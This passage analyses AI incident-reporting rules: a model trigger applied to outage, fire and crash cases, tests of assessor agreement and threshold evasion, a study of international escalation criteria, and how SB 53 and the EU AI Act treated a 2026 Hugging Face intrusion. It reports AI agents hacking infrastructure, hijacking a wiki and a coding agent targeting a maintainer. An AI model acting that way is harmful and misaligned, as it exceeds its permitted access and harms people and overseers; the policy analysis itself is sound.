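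9. Rate trigger: Each month, the vendor must add up the events at all its customers for each version of its system. It must report if the total exceeds a limit that chance alone would exceed in only 5% of years.
10. Review: After three years, the authority must publish the results of the tests described below, and the legislature must renew, amend or end the rule. If a definition changes, the authority must keep counting under the old one for a year.

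The severity threshold for power cuts resembles the FCC's user-minutes threshold but has no minimum duration, so a short failure that affects a million people counts. The table applies the trigger to the three cases, assuming that the crash in the injury case put someone in hospital and that the crew in the ignition case would otherwise have trimmed the tree 11 months before the fire.

| | Outage case | Ignition case | Injury case |
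|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 40,000 customers for 50 minutes, or 2 million customer-minutes | A fire that spreads more than one metre | A hospital admission |
| AI task within the window | That day's demand forecast | The ranking that postponed the trimming | Steering, until four seconds before the impact |
| Provisional report due | 15 days after the operator learns of the outage | At most 45 days after the fire | 5 days after the manufacturer learns of the crash |

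All three reports would probably start with the grade "possible", which has no effect on the duty to report.

Each condition in clause 3 covers events that the other would miss. If the driver-assistance system had handed back control 45 seconds before the crash, condition (a) would not apply, but the driver's complaint would still require a report under condition (b). Together, the clauses on evidence and look-back give a utility a good reason to keep its rankings for the full 24 months, because if it deleted them after six months, it would have to report every vegetation fire.

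The trigger still has gaps. If the fire started 30 months after the postponed visit, the utility might no longer have the ranking, and nothing would suggest an AI link. The rate trigger might reveal the pattern, but only if many trees had the same problem.

Reasonable designers would differ most over condition (a), which requires a report even when the forecast was accurate. Under the cost rule, involvement alone does not justify a $4,000 report on a hospital admission if AI contributes to only 3% of such events. One designer might therefore limit condition (a) to deaths, while another might keep it for every event and shorten the form, because it is the only part of the attribution rule that does not rely on an interested party's judgment of causation. The choice depends largely on how long a report takes, which an authority could measure in a six-month trial.

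### Replaying incidents one day at a time

A replay shows what the rule would have required during a real incident. An analyst collects the dated records, such as logs, emails and press statements, and shows them to an assessor one day at a time. For each day, the assessor writes down whether the rule requires a report, and under which clause, before seeing the next day's records.

The order matters because people who know how an incident ended tend to think the cause was obvious from the start. In the injury case, the manufacturer learns only on day 75 that the system had lost the lane before it warned the driver. An assessor who read the whole file at once might conclude that a "reasonable likelihood" rule would have required a report on day 5, but someone who had seen only the driver's complaint and the log might well disagree.

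The choice of incidents can also make the rule look better than it is. In most cases from an AI incident database, somebody has already found the AI link, so testing the rule on them can't show how often it would miss a link that nobody suspected. A random sample of outages and fires from operators' own records is better for measuring this and for counting needless reports. The sample would contain few AI cases, though, so the analyst still needs the known ones to measure how quickly the rule produces a report.

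Replaying past incidents can expose gaps that are hard to see in the rule's text. The model trigger would not have required a report on Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, even for the wrong bot scores, because clause 2 has no measure for online services and scoring web traffic is not a listed task. A legislature that wanted reports on such outages would have to add such a measure and list that task.

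### Measuring whether assessors agree

Companies with the same facts should reach the same answer about whether to report. To test this, two people classify the same files separately. Suppose that out of 100 files, they agree that 20 are reportable and 60 are not. They disagree on the other 20, and each person calls 10 of those reportable.

They agree on 80% of the files, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Each says yes to 30 files and no to 70, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a version of the agreement measure for two assessors, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

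kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

That result is moderate, and with only 100 files, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. We would need a much higher score, or many more files, to be confident that a second draft of the rule was clearer.

Kappa can stay almost the same even when one assessor says yes far more often than the other, which is the problem a regulator cares about most. Suppose one assessor works for a manufacturer and the other for the authority, and the authority's assessor says yes to 18 of the 20 split files. Kappa barely changes, at 0.54, although the authority's assessor would report 38 events and the manufacturer's only 22. The authority should therefore publish the full counts and ask assessors to answer each clause separately, to show which wording they read differently. If most of the splits came from whether a hand-adjusted forecast was still an AI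 forecast, adding one sentence to the rule could resolve them.

### Looking for evasion

Any limit gives companies a reason to stay below it. To check the limit of 1 million customer-minutes, an analyst can compare the number of power cuts from 900,000 to 1 million with the number from 1 million to 1.1 million. Smaller power cuts are more common, so perhaps 55 of every 100 in the two ranges should be in the lower one. If 70 of 100 are, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven is less than 1 in 500.

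Such bunching may be harmless, or even good for customers, if crews hurried to restore power before the limit. Electricity meters record when the power came back, so they can help distinguish faster repairs from false reporting. But the analyst also needs data on events below the limit, which nobody has to report, so the rule should require operators to log power cuts lasting at least, say, half the limit. A similar comparison could show whether an unusual number of driver-assistance systems hand back control 31 to 40 seconds before a crash.

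A company can also stop calling its product AI. To detect this, the authority can compare the AI tools that operators list each year with the vendors' release histories. If a forecasting product disappears from the list but its version numbers continue, the authority can ask what changed. It can also give an engineer technical descriptions of several products, without their names or marketing, and ask which ones meet the legal definition.

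A more durable rule would cover any software that performs a listed task, and reporters would state on the form whether it uses AI. Relabelling a product would then change that answer but not the duty to report. The authority would receive more reports, including some about old statistical forecasts, but it could compare those with the AI forecasts.

Some companies will accept that a tool is AI but attribute the event to something else, as Amazon did when it called the AWS outage "user error". That explanation may be honest. Under clause 3, the company can include it in the report but can't use it as a reason not to file one.

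### The 2026 stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues have published one of the few tests of this kind for AI. They started with 27 considerations, drawn from AI regulation and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors apply the criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question |
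|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 on a five-level scale? |
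| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries? |

The weights in the third criterion are the numbers that make up a trained model. Each incident gets one of three results: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

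Gomez and colleagues asked at which criterion each of ten incidents would have been escalated and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
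| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
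| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

The criteria worked reliably for incidents that had a clear beginning, were severe on their own and had an identifiable AI role, which are also the easy cases for a reporting trigger. The image and chatbot incidents were harder. Gomez and colleagues found that both met the severity criterion once assessors grouped many small harms together, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both escalations therefore depended on how assessors judged that different harms should be added up, and another assessor could have judged differently.

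Gomez and colleagues use the test and a reading of existing laws to identify four patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents. First, many rules require a report only once harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see a danger but not its consequences. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, any resulting harm will happen outside the developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with international health rules, which require a country to report smallpox immediately, whatever the number of cases.

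The second pattern is assessing each incident on its own. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a rule that judged each image separately could rate every one as moderate. The third pattern is setting a legal threshold that companies can't readily test events against. The EU's AI Act counts certain infringements of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents, but a developer would first have to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend finding such problems in tabletop exercises and agreeing on measurable substitutes for these thresholds before an incident occurs. The fourth pattern is treating continuing harms as single events, which tolerance-based monitoring is meant to correct.

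The model trigger avoids some of these problems. Its rate trigger groups small events, and a company can calculate customer-minutes from its own records. But it still applies only after harm has occurred, and it does not cover continuing harms such as psychological dependence on a chatbot.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and that other assessors might have made different judgement calls in the walkthroughs. They did not measure agreement between independent assessors. The same team designed the criteria and judged the results, with no outside standard for the right answer. None of the ten incidents was a power cut, a fire or a car crash, so the test is useful mainly as a method that an infrastructure regulator could copy.

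### When nobody has confirmed the AI link

The ricin plot failed Gomez and colleagues' first criterion because its AI link was unconfirmed. The accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, so they may not have needed a chatbot. Excluding the case is defensible for an international body, because governments would soon stop responding to alerts if they received one for every plot that might have involved a chatbot.

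But the order of the criteria makes the result depend too heavily on one unknown fact. If investigators had found that a chatbot helped with the poison, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation, so the same case could receive the lowest result or the highest. The assessment also ended before the near-miss criterion, which might have suited the case well. The first criterion includes a level of confidence, but that is of little use if low confidence ends the assessment.

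A better first criterion would have a third answer, "unconfirmed", which keeps the case open and sets a date for checking again. In the ricin case, a national authority could ask the police whether the suspects' devices contained relevant chatbot conversations. If the police found none, the authority could close the case and record why. Checking takes little effort compared with the harm at stake, so the cost rule also favours it.

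The model trigger would have missed the plot as well. Police stopped it before anyone was hurt, so it does not meet the severity threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident under two laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nobody disputed for long that AI was responsible, but the incident shows how differently two authorities can treat the same event because of the parts of a trigger that don't concern AI causation.

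Under California's SB 53, developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces, has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
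- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside certain evaluations

A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

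Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly broader definition, under which stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage. That wording, which FindLaw reproduces, comes from the law's whistleblower provisions. An employee could therefore encounter a critical safety incident, as those provisions define it, that the company does not have to report under SB 53's reporting provisions.

SB 53's procedure is also awkward for ambiguous events. According to Counsel Stack, the reporting form must require a developer to explain why the incident qualifies, so an unsure developer has to argue for a conclusion it has not reached. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. A form for provisional reports would let the developer say it is unsure and would require it to update the report when it learns more.

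OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to a Commission official quoted in Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's incidents were separate intrusions by its Claude models. A briefing is not the same as a formal report, and it is unclear whether the AI Act required one. Bastians and Herbosch consider the OpenAI incident reportable. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the relevant duties apply to models on the market, while the main model in this incident was for internal research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also notes that the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

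OpenAI also handled two other incidents inconsistently. It filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Yet Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the event did not obviously meet the act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI had filed no formal report on the other incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared in September. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. If one company can report so inconsistently under one law, comparing companies' report counts would reveal little about their safety.

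The legal consequences did not depend on the reporting threshold either. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, although state officials had said the company did not have to report it (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). In the EU, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A company that doesn't report an event because it is below the threshold may therefore gain little legal protection.

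OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This matters beyond California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Lowering the death threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, since nobody was reported hurt. To cover incidents like it, the state would have to include some events that cause little or no physical harm.

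### Whether to require reports of near misses

The rule could make near misses reportable. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, but they found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. One example from their own test is the exposed database at Moltbook. They rated the harm it caused at level 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the database.

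Near misses are especially useful when causation is hard to establish. After a blackout, the grid operator and the vendor can argue for months about whether the forecast or the generator was to blame. If the forecast is just as wrong on a day when every generator keeps running, they have less reason to argue because there is no harm to attribute, and the authority can learn that the forecast was wrong without deciding what it caused.

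The most obvious drawback is volume. If the healthcare estimate that Wei and Heim cite also held for AI, 100 reports of harm could be accompanied by 30,000 near-miss reports. Those near-miss reports would cost $120 million at the illustrative $4,000 each, or about $7.6 million at NHTSA's $253. Few of them would justify a full investigation.

A near miss is also hard to define. Almost any bad forecast could have contributed to a blackout if enough other things had gone wrong that day, so one operator might report every error and another none. A drafter can avoid this by choosing a measurable condition for each task. For demand forecasts, the condition could be an error larger than half the day's reserve. An error of 300 megawatts against a reserve of 500 would qualify, whether or not a generator tripped. If 50 operators each had six such days a year, the authority would receive 300 short records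 a year. These would cost about $76,000 in total if each took as long as one of NHTSA's crash reports. These figures are also illustrative.

Compulsory reporting might also make people less candid. Often only the person who made or caught a mistake knows about a near miss, whereas a fire leaves evidence that an inspector can find. If reporting a near miss could harm that person's career or give a plaintiff evidence, they may keep quiet, and the authority would have little chance of finding out. A safe harbour would help, but people could still fear their own employer. This is a strong argument for keeping reports voluntary when they depend on someone's account, but a weaker one for forecast errors, which a computer can calculate and record every day.

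Some developers already have to pay attention to near misses. Hennis, writing for a training company, points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses, but the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models mentions them three times. For example, companies that follow the code must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. These companies therefore need some way to track near misses, so sending a summary to the authority would add less work than if they were starting from nothing.

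The best compromise is probably an eleventh clause that requires operators to log a short list of measurable near misses and send the authority a monthly count. The authority could ask for a full report when a count rose or when several operators had the same problem with one version of a system. Staff could report anything else voluntarily and in confidence. For tree rankings, the near miss could be a crew finding a postponed tree already touching a line. The utility and the authority could then question the model's rankings before a fire started.
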